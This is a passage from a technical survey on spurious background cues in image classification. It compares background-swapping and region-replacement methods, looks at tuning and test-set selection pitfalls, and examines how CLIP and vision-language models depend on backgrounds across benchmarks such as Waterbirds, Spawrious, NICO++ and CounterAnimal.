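Here $x_i$ is the picture with the bird, $b_j$ is a filled-in background from another picture, and $m$ is 1 wherever the bird is and 0 elsewhere. The label is always the bird's. For each kind of bird, the program draws half of the backgrounds from waterbird pictures and half from landbird pictures. Water is then equally common with both kinds, so the classifier can't reduce its loss by using the water.

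Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds with no link to the background, and it reached 91.9% accuracy in the worst group. AutoBackSwap's result without exceptions, 92.2%, comes from a different study with different training settings, but it suggests that the method closes roughly the whole gap on Waterbirds.

However, the method still made some use of exceptions. Roder and Schweighofer tuned all the methods on the version with exceptions, partly by their worst-group accuracy on held-out pictures, which included waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. They then reused those settings for the version without exceptions.

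The method doesn't need perfect cutting and filling. Filling the holes with the background's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Marking too many squares as "bird" did little harm, but marking too few lowered accuracy sharply, presumably because the cut-out birds were incomplete and parts of them stayed in the backgrounds.

On Spawrious, the benchmark of generated dogs, AutoBackSwap helped less:

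| Test | Plain training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | AutoBackSwap, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 72.5% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 92.6% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 78.0% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% |

Group DRO was less accurate than plain training in all three many-to-many tests, where each pair of breeds appears with only one pair of backgrounds in the training set. AutoBackSwap improved on plain training in every test but the easiest. Its accuracy averaged 92.3% over the six tests, compared with 85.1% for plain training. This 7.2-point gain is about half the difference between plain training and the 98% to 99% that networks in the original Spawrious study scored when breeds had the same backgrounds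 in testing as in training.

The remaining errors may come from the dogs themselves. If the image generator drew bulldogs differently on beaches, a bulldog cut out of a beach picture keeps those differences when the program pastes it into a desert. The same problem would limit the method on NICO, where the researchers did not test it, because pasting a standing dog into a lake doesn't show the network what a swimming dog looks like.

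The largest improvement was on generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks, where worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%.

Not every way of mixing pictures helps. Roder and Schweighofer also tried the two kinds of blending that had worked well in the NICO Challenge, together with random colour changes. Worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9% on Waterbirds without exceptions, and it also fell in all six Spawrious tests. They suspect that blending strengthened the bias. One possible reason is that blending mixes the labels by area, so a patch of snow from a dog photograph makes the label partly "dog" even if the patch contains no part of the dog. AutoBackSwap avoids this because the background never affects the label.

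### New backgrounds from an image generator

AutoBackSwap can only reuse backgrounds from the training set. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses an image generator to create new ones. Existing programs find and outline the animal, and the generator then replaces everything around it, using descriptions such as "a dense grassy field". The method makes four new versions of each training photograph.

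Before teaching the network any class names, they train it to give two versions of the same animal similar features. For versions $u$ and $v$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_u, z_v)/\tau}}{\sum_{n \ne u} e^{\,\text{sim}(z_u, z_n)/\tau}}$$

where $z$ is the list of features for a picture, "sim" measures how similar two lists are, $\tau$ is a constant and the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch. The loss is small when the two versions resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Since they share the animal and not the background, the network has to rely on the animal. It then learns the classes with group DRO, after a short period in which all groups have equal weights.

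The method reached 92.5% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for plain training. Accuracy fell to 89.6% without the step that matches the versions, and to 85.8% without the smaller adjustments for the early layers during the final stage. The method therefore depends at least as much on careful training as on matching the versions.

Yadav and colleagues also built a test from the foxes and wolves in NICO++. They trained on photographs on grass, on rock, in water and outdoors, and tested on autumn and dim photographs:

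| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 74.9% | 90.9% |
| Group DRO | 76.1% | 91.3% |
| DFR | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Generated backgrounds | 87.4% | 94.0% |

The generator's descriptions left out autumn and dim light so that the network wouldn't train on the test contexts. But all 115 photographs set aside for validation, which is used to choose settings, show autumn or dim light. The scores therefore don't measure how well the method would do in contexts nobody had photographs of.

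This may matter even more for DFR, which normally retrains a model's last layer on the validation photographs. If it did so here, the model learned directly from photographs of foxes and wolves in the test contexts. The top two scores are also practically equal, since each varied by almost four points between runs.

### Replacing regions instead of whole backgrounds

Rank2Replace, the method that swaps the less relevant regions between photographs, doesn't need an outline of the animal. A large model that handles images and text ranks the regions. Feng and colleagues compared it with older methods on the official NICO++ splits, giving every method the same fixed image features. These are averages over the three splits:

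| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 61.9% |
| SWAD | 61.8% |
| Group DRO | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 60.6% |
| IRM | 60.6% |
| DFR | 55.2% |
| Keeping only the top-ranked regions | 70.5% |
| Rank2Replace | 70.8% |

None of the older methods in the table beat plain training. A few other methods that don't use the ranking did, but by at most 0.4 points. The comparison somewhat disadvantages methods that use context labels, because the labels were predicted by a model rather than taken from NICO++. Because the features were fixed, the methods could also change less than in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable. DFR probably did worst because it had to balance 240 groups (60 classes in four contexts), with only about 40 photographs in each for retraining the last layer.

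Rank2Replace's gain of nine points is large, but on NICO++, discarding the low-ranked regions worked almost as well as the swaps. Most of the improvement seems to come from using the large model to identify which regions show the object. The standard version also has to run this model at test time, which adds about a quarter of a second per photograph. Another version uses it only during training and does about as well on average over four datasets.

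Rank2Replace has trouble when the misleading cue is not in a separate region of the image. On CelebA, a collection of portraits in which hair colour is linked to gender, its worst-group accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 84.1% for DFR. Swapping regions can't easily separate a person's hair from the rest of their face. A dog's posture would be a similar problem on NICO.

### Does careful tuning erase the gains?

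Many methods outperform plain training in the papers that introduce them but do worse when someone else tests them. The best-known example is DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets for domain generalization. Lynch and colleagues report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed, tuned plain training and the specialised methods with equal care and found that all of them did about equally well on average.

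Lynch and colleagues followed the same tuning procedure on Spawrious and got a different result. With a ResNet-50, CORAL averaged 77.5% over the six tests, while plain training averaged 70.2%. The choice of datasets may explain the difference. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves questioned whether the DomainBed tests can be solved, since it isn't clear that a network trained on photographs can learn to recognize cartoons.

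Other results on Spawrious make CORAL's advantage look less secure. In the 2026 tests by Roder and Schweighofer, also with a ResNet-50, CORAL averaged 85.9% and plain training 85.1%. Plain training did better than in the original study, and CORAL's lead shrank from seven points to less than one. These averages cover all six tests because the two studies label the many-to-many tests differently. The ranking in the original study also depended on the network. MMD-AAE, which like CORAL matches features across contexts, was the best of six methods with a ResNet-18 but no better than plain training with a ResNet-50.

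IRM helped little on Spawrious with either size of network, perhaps because the background predicts the breed equally well in both training sets. In the one-to-one tests, the share of bulldogs shown in the jungle differs between the two sets, which should reveal that the link is unreliable, but every dog shown in the jungle is a bulldog in both. A classifier that uses the jungle to predict "bulldog" is therefore equally accurate in both sets, so IRM would not penalise it.

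The DomainBed result seems to hold for most methods that adjust the loss, at least when the test contexts are new. It doesn't hold for methods that add new information. AutoBackSwap beat well-tuned plain training by seven points on Spawrious, but it also used information about where the dogs were in the images.

### Choosing a model by its test score

Some published gains come from using the test images to choose the model. If a researcher trains 20 equally good networks, their test scores will differ only by chance, and the best will typically score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Based on the variation between runs of plain training, reporting only the best score would add about 1.5 points on PACS, the collection of photographs and drawings, but only 0.2 on NICO++.

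Choosing settings by test score can also produce gains that aren't due to chance. Most methods have a setting for their strength, such as $\lambda$ in CORAL, and setting it to zero gives plain training. A researcher who picks $\lambda$ by test score will almost never report a result worse than plain training, even if the method is useless. The chosen value may really suit the test contexts, but nobody could have known that without labelled photographs from them.

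Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy a method gains when the test photographs guide the choice of model, compared with held-out photographs from the training contexts:

| Method | PACS | VLCS (four older photo collections) | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 2.66 | 3.59 | 0.39 |
| Group DRO | 2.09 | 4.93 | 0.16 |
| IRM | 4.14 | 5.77 | 0.00 |
| CORAL | 1.18 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| EoA | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

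On PACS and VLCS, how a model is selected can matter more than how it is trained. Selection has a much smaller effect on NICO++, where it could explain Group DRO's lead of 0.18 points over plain training but not EoA's lead of 1.80 points.

A researcher can avoid the problem by holding back one of the training contexts. To prepare a dog classifier for streets, for example, they could train on snow and beaches, choose the settings by accuracy on grass, and use the street photographs only once, at the end. This leaves fewer contexts for training, but it tests each setting on a context the network hasn't seen, without using any information about streets.

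## Do large pretrained models still depend on the background?

Many people now use a large model pretrained on hundreds of millions or even billions of web pictures instead of training a classifier on their own photographs. These models do well on both NICO and NICO++, but the accuracy of some still falls by as much as 54 points when only the background changes.

### Classifying by class name

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model of this kind. Its two networks are an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training on captioned pictures adjusts both networks so that a picture's features are more similar to those of its own caption than to those of other captions.

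To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP's answer is the class whose sentence is most similar to the photograph:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z,\,u_y)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\,\text{sim}(z,\,u_c)/\tau}}$$

Here $z$ is the list of features for the photograph, $u_c$ is the list for the sentence about class $c$, and $\tau$ is a constant. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and the similarities are 0.28 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 95%. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model doesn't train on any of the task's own pictures.

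Other groups have since trained models with the same design on other collections, so "CLIP" now refers to a whole family of models.

### Close to the oracle on NICO++

*Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on the six public contexts of NICO++. The last column below compares CLIP's accuracy with that of the oracle in the official splits, a ResNet-50 trained on other photographs from the test contexts.

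| Context | CLIP, zero-shot | Difference from the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 90.4% | +0.1 |
| Rock | 89.8% | −0.2 |
| Autumn | 89.0% | −2.2 |
| Dim | 87.9% | −1.4 |
| Outdoor | 85.8% | −2.8 |
| Water | 82.5% | −3.7 |

CLIP averaged 87.6%, compared with about 89% for the oracle and 77% for plain training, without using the NICO++ training set at all.

This doesn't show that CLIP is free of context bias. The official splits test a model on contexts missing from its training data, and probably none of these contexts is missing from CLIP's. Its training pictures almost certainly include dogs in ponds, in autumn leaves and in dim rooms. They may even include some of the test photographs, because CLIP's training pictures and the NICO++ photographs were both collected from the web. The organisers of the NICO Challenge banned pretrained networks to avoid this kind of leak.

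The scores rule out the crudest kind of bias, in which a classifier chooses the class mainly by the surroundings. Every class appears in every context, so a classifier with this bias would get most of the water photographs wrong.

CLIP does much worse on pictures that people seldom post with captions. Wang and colleagues found that one version averaged 33.9% accuracy on camera-trap photographs from four places, and only 19.9% at the hardest place. A network of the same size, given standard training on the other three places each time, averaged 53.6%. CLIP's high scores on NICO++ therefore probably depend on how closely the benchmark's photographs resemble CLIP's training pictures.

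Some of CLIP's errors on NICO++ may also have little to do with context. Wang and colleagues added a small number of adjustable inputs to CLIP and trained only those inputs, using autumn, rock, dim and grass photographs. Accuracy on outdoor photographs rose from 85.8% to 90.1%. The training probably taught the model how NICO++ uses its class names, which would help in any context.

### Dogs, cats and buses in their worst contexts

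An average over many classes can hide a weak one. Peng and colleagues tested CLIP on the original NICO and reported how accurate it was for each class in all its contexts and in its worst one. Their models had learned from LAION-2B, a collection of 2.3 billion captioned pictures. These are some of the results for one of the smaller models, ViT-B/16:

| Class | All contexts | Worst context |
|---|---|---|
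| Dog | 96.62% | 94.25% |
| Cat | 94.82% | 74.51% |
| Bus | 96.89% | 73.33% |
| Car | 93.45% | 69.44% |
| Truck | 95.63% | 72.73% |
| Elephant | 99.83% | 98.55% |

CLIP's worst context for dogs is probably the street, because NICO has 87 photographs of dogs in streets and classifying 82 of them correctly gives 94.25%. At that accuracy, CLIP rarely makes the winter classifier's mistake.

The low figures for cats and vehicles are harder to interpret. Some seem to come from very few photographs. The figure for buses, for example, fits 33 correct out of 45 photographs, so a single photograph would change it by two points. Picking the lowest of about ten such percentages also makes a class look worse than it is. As with any comparison of NICO contexts, the object can change along with its surroundings.

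### Waterbirds without training

Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water, provides a cleaner test. Its test set divides each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the birds should be about equally easy to recognize on both. Peng and colleagues report these accuracies for three sizes of CLIP, from smallest to largest:

| Model | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
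|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 88.5% | 34.6% | 94.4% | 59.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 95.3% | 52.5% | 92.5% | 71.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | 96.3% | 71.7% | 68.9% | 41.3% |

All three models are much less accurate when the background doesn't match the bird. Poor knowledge of birds can't explain this by itself, because a model that didn't know which species count as waterbirds and ignored the background would do equally badly on land and on water.

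A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much each problem contributes. Suppose the smallest model follows the background in a share $b$ of the pictures and the bird in the rest, where it is right with probability $k$. It got 91.4% right on matching backgrounds and 46.8% on mismatched ones, averaging over the two kinds of bird. So

$$b + (1-b)k = 0.914, \qquad (1-b)k = 0.468$$

which gives $b = 0.45$ and $k = 0.85$. Out of 100 birds on mismatched backgrounds, the model misclassifies 53. By this estimate, about 45 of those errors come from the background and the other 8 or so from not knowing the bird.

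The two causes interact. CLIP's features combine the bird and the background, so the background would change a model's answer less often if the model were better at recognizing waterbirds. The class names may also contribute, since people who post a picture of a sparrow rarely call it a "landbird".

Worst-group accuracy can be a misleading measure of how much a model depends on the background. The largest model has a worst-group accuracy of 41.3%, below the middle model's 52.5%. But a mismatched background lowers the largest model's accuracy by 26 points on average, compared with 32 for the middle model. Its worst-group accuracy is low partly because it predicts "landbird" too often, even for waterbirds on water.

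Roder and Schweighofer tested an even larger version of CLIP, which got 31.5% right in the worst group and 60.0% on average. Guessing would get 50%. They don't report its scores for all four groups, so we can't break down its errors in the same way.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 83.6% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, compared with 52.5% for the model of the same size that Peng and colleagues used. The two models were trained on different data, and the researchers may also have used different words to describe the birds, so a score for one version of CLIP is a poor guide to how CLIP models in general do on Waterbirds.

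The test that Rubinstein and colleagues ran on ImageNet-9 also suggests a weaker bias. The same OpenAI CLIP model classified 91.9% of objects correctly on random backgrounds, compared with about 76% for the older ResNet-50s in the original study. When the researchers removed the background, using the correct labels to help find the object, CLIP's accuracy rose to 95.2%, so random backgrounds probably lowered it by only about three points. The test's nine classes have familiar names such as "dog" and "fish", which may make the objects easier to match.

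### Told to ignore the background

Roder and Schweighofer also tested Qwen3-VL, a 2025 Alibaba model that answers written questions about pictures. They asked it whether each picture showed a landbird or a waterbird species and told it to ignore the background. It got 86.5% right on average and 70.6% in the worst group. Its worst-group score was much better than their CLIP model's, but slightly worse than the 74.9% that a ResNet-50 with plain training reached in the same study.

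Without the instruction, the model's accuracy dropped significantly. Because the pictures were the same, this is fairly direct evidence that the background influences its answers by default. The instruction might also have helped by making the question clearer.

On Spawrious, the benchmark of generated dogs, both models did much better:

| Test | CLIP, worst group | Qwen3-VL, worst group |
|---|---|---|
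| One-to-one, easy | 79.6% | 72.8% |
| One-to-one, medium | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| One-to-one, hard | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 92.4% | 85.7% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 87.2% | 81.8% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 79.9% | 73.8% |

CLIP averaged 94.1% over the six tests and Qwen3-VL 89.3%. AutoBackSwap, which trains on copies of the dogs with swapped backgrounds, averaged 92.3%.

The comparison is unfair to the networks that trained on Spawrious, because the test changes the links between breed and background that they learned. CLIP and Qwen3-VL did not train on the Spawrious training set, so for them the six tests are just six mixtures of breeds and backgrounds. Their scores don't measure how they would perform after further training on photographs in which every bulldog is in a jungle.

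Roder and Schweighofer say the results are good because pictures of dogs are common in the models' training data and the breeds aren't strongly linked to the test backgrounds. The birds in Waterbirds are less common in that data and more strongly linked to their backgrounds. Ducks spend their time on water, for example, so a model can learn that link from ordinary web pictures.

The remaining errors on Spawrious could come from either the breed or the background. If CLIP confuses labradors with other breeds equally often on snow, in deserts and on beaches, it has trouble with the breed. If the errors are concentrated on one background, the background is a more likely cause, though the image generator may also have drawn the dogs differently there. Distinguishing these explanations requires the accuracy for each of the 24 combinations of breed and background, but the study reports only the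 average and worst-group accuracy for each test.

### Subtracting the background's contribution

Peng and colleagues explain CLIP's bias by splitting a picture's features into parts. If $t$ is the list of features for a sentence such as "a photo of a dog", the similarity score is

$$S = \langle e_{\text{object}}, t\rangle + \langle e_{\text{context}}, t\rangle + \langle r, t\rangle + \text{remainder}$$

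The angle brackets denote similarity. The first term comes from the dog, the second from its surroundings, and $r$ is what the two contribute only in combination. The second term can be large because CLIP learns by matching pictures to their captions, and when dogs and snow often occur together, making the features of snow more similar to the word "dog" improves the matching.

The strength of this pull depends on how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance:

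$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{p(\text{dog, snow})}{p(\text{dog})\,p(\text{snow})}$$

If 10% of dog pictures contain snow, compared with 4% of all pictures, the result is $\ln 2.5 = 0.92$. If dogs and snow were unrelated, it would be zero.

Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, also found that CLIP's image features contain much besides the class. The features carry a lot of information about whether a picture is a photo, a painting, a cartoon or a sketch, while the features of captions carry almost none. But this test covered styles rather than backgrounds, and features can contain information that doesn't affect the model's answer.

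The correction by Peng and colleagues tries to remove the second term without any retraining. It begins by comparing each small patch of the picture with every class name. A patch counts as background to the extent that it matches none of them:

$$w_{\text{background}} = 1 - \max_c \, \sigma\big(S(\text{patch}, c)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a number between zero and one. Averaging the patches with these weights gives a list of features for the background alone. The method then subtracts the background's score for each class from the whole picture's score.

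Suppose CLIP scores a picture of a dog in a street 0.27 for "cat" and 0.26 for "dog", and so labels it "cat". If the background alone scores 0.20 for "cat" and 0.17 for "dog", subtracting the background's scores leaves 0.07 for "cat" and 0.09 for "dog", and the label changes to "dog".

The method also mixes the object's features with those of many other scenes, scores each mixture, and combines the average score with the result of the subtraction. The scenes can come from photographs of places, other pictures in the test, or sentences that a language model writes. This resembles pasting the dog onto new backgrounds, but it takes very little computing because it changes only the features.

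On Waterbirds, the version with photographed scenes raised the smallest model's worst-group accuracy from 34.6% to 79.2%. All four groups scored between 79% and 81%, as we would expect if the background no longer mattered and the remaining errors came from the birds. However, the researchers chose the 16 kinds of scene after looking at the dataset's backgrounds, so the method might do less well on pictures from an unknown source.

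Results elsewhere are more mixed. UrbanCars is a dataset of city and country cars, each pasted onto a background with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. ViT-B/16 classified 82.0% of the cars correctly when the background and the object both matched the car, 70.0% when the object didn't match, and 37.2% when the background didn't. The correction raised the last figure only to between 45.6% and 48.0%.

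On NICO, the correction raised the same model's accuracy on cats in their worst context from 74.5% to at least 82.4%, and on buses from 73.3% to 91.1%. Accuracy on dogs rose by at most one point. With the smaller ViT-B/32, accuracy on dogs in their worst context fell from 93.4% to between 90.7% and 91.9%.

The method relies on CLIP to find the background, which is likely a weakness. If CLIP strongly associates snow with dogs, a patch of snow may match the word "dog" so well that the method treats it as part of the dog. The correction could then fail where the bias is strongest.

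Users can also try describing the scene in the class sentences, for example "a photo of a cat in the ocean". Peng and colleagues show two pictures that the model classified correctly when given a precise description of the scene. Wrong descriptions sometimes led to new mistakes, so this helps only if the user already knows the background.

### The dispute over CounterAnimal

CounterAnimal, a 2024 dataset, tests CLIP on real photographs instead of pasted composites. The photographs come from the nature website iNaturalist and cover 45 kinds of animal. One set shows each animal on a typical background, such as polar bears on snow, and the other shows it on a less common one, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP models are consistently more accurate on the first set, which the dataset's creators attributed to spurious background cues. Rubinstein and colleagues measured a gap of 15.0 points for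 OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

The researchers then measured how much of the gap remained without the backgrounds. They used a program to outline the objects in each photograph, kept one object, replaced everything else with grey and cropped the picture around that object. The gap shrank to 8.5 points. They had chosen which object to keep by using the correct label, which wouldn't be available in practice, but choosing without the label gave a gap of 8.8 points.

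So the background seems to account for a little under half of the gap. The true share could be lower, because cropping also enlarges small animals, or higher, because imperfect outlines may leave some of the background visible. The rest is probably due to harder photographs in the second set.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue in *Concept Regions Matter* that the background matters even less. They point out that the photographs in CounterAnimal were divided according to CLIP's accuracy. This division guarantees that CLIP will be less accurate on one set, whatever makes that set harder.

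To find out what caused the errors, they grouped the patches of each picture into regions with similar features. They then stopped CLIP from using one region at a time and measured how far the score for its answer fell. With $\Delta s_k$ as the fall for region $k$, the region's importance is

$$w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

If the most important regions lay mostly outside the animal's outline, they counted the error as caused by the background. For the other errors, they asked GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, whether the wrong class looks similar to the right one, as a jaguar does to a cheetah.

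| | Typical backgrounds | Less common backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that ViT-B/16 got wrong | 32.1% | 46.6% |
| Share of those errors driven by the background | 6.23% | 7.26% |

Multiplying the rows gives background-driven errors on 2.0% of the photographs in the first set and 3.4% in the second. This 1.4-point difference is about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap. Confusions between similar-looking classes made up 60.4% of all errors.

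This probably underestimates the role of the background. The method measures which regions support the wrong answer, not which regions made CLIP score that answer above the right one. If CLIP labels a polar bear on dirt "brown bear", most of the support for that label may come from the animal, because it is obviously a bear. But the dirt could still be why CLIP chose "brown bear" over "polar bear". Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar classes, even though removing the background might correct it. That may be why the test by Rubinstein and colleagues gives the background a much larger share.

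### Background, viewpoint and size

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a dataset that varies one factor at a time. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image editor to place every object on 20 backgrounds, producing 33,000 pictures. They then changed the viewpoint, size, rotation and other properties of each picture.

Replacing the backgrounds of photographs lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The drop is measured against accuracy on unedited photographs, so damage from the editing may account for part of it.

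The next table shows the results of further changes to the pictures with new backgrounds. It compares OpenAI's ViT-B/16 with a version of ViT-H/14, the most accurate of the 18 models they tested. The "background share" is the share of errors they attribute to the background.

| Further change | ViT-B/16, accuracy | ViT-B/16, background share | ViT-H/14, accuracy | ViT-H/14, background share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
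| None | 52.2% | 15.6% | 65.2% | 15.9% |
| Left-right flip | 52.3% | 13.8% | 65.4% | 13.4% |
| Rotation | 42.6% | 16.0% | 61.7% | 15.4% |
| Viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 36.7% | 16.8% |
| Size | 25.0% | 33.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

Changing the viewpoint or the size lowered both models' scores by at least another 25 points, so these changes can do as much harm as a new background. But the experiment doesn't show that they caused the gap in CounterAnimal, because nobody measured how much viewpoint and size differ between its two sets. The main evidence for a difference is a few examples, such as flamingos in different poses.

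Changing the animal's size also doubled the share of errors due to the background. When the animal takes up less of the picture, the model has less information about it and depends more on the surroundings. That often helps in ordinary photographs, but not in COVAR, because the editor placed the objects in settings that provide little information about their class.

ViT-H/14 seems to depend less on the background than the smaller ViT-B/16, though it still makes many background-driven errors. When only the background changes, these errors affect about 5.5% of all pictures for ViT-H/14 and 7.5% for ViT-B/16. With changes of size, the figures are 18% and 25%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem, because they measure the background's share of the errors, which hardly falls since the larger model makes fewer errors overall.

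### Models that describe pictures

When a model describes a picture in words, the scene can also lead it to report things that aren't there. Peng and colleagues show that CLIP gives high scores to some class names even for pictures that contain only a background. This does limited harm in zero-shot classification, because CLIP has to choose one of the classes anyway. It can do more harm in a chat model, which may be asked whether there is a dog in a picture that has none.

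Llama 3.2 made errors of this kind in the test by Hosseini and colleagues, when it wrongly reported fire hydrants in street scenes. Telling a model to ignore the background, as Roder and Schweighofer did with Qwen3-VL, might reduce such false reports, but their test can't show whether it does because every picture contained a bird or a dog.
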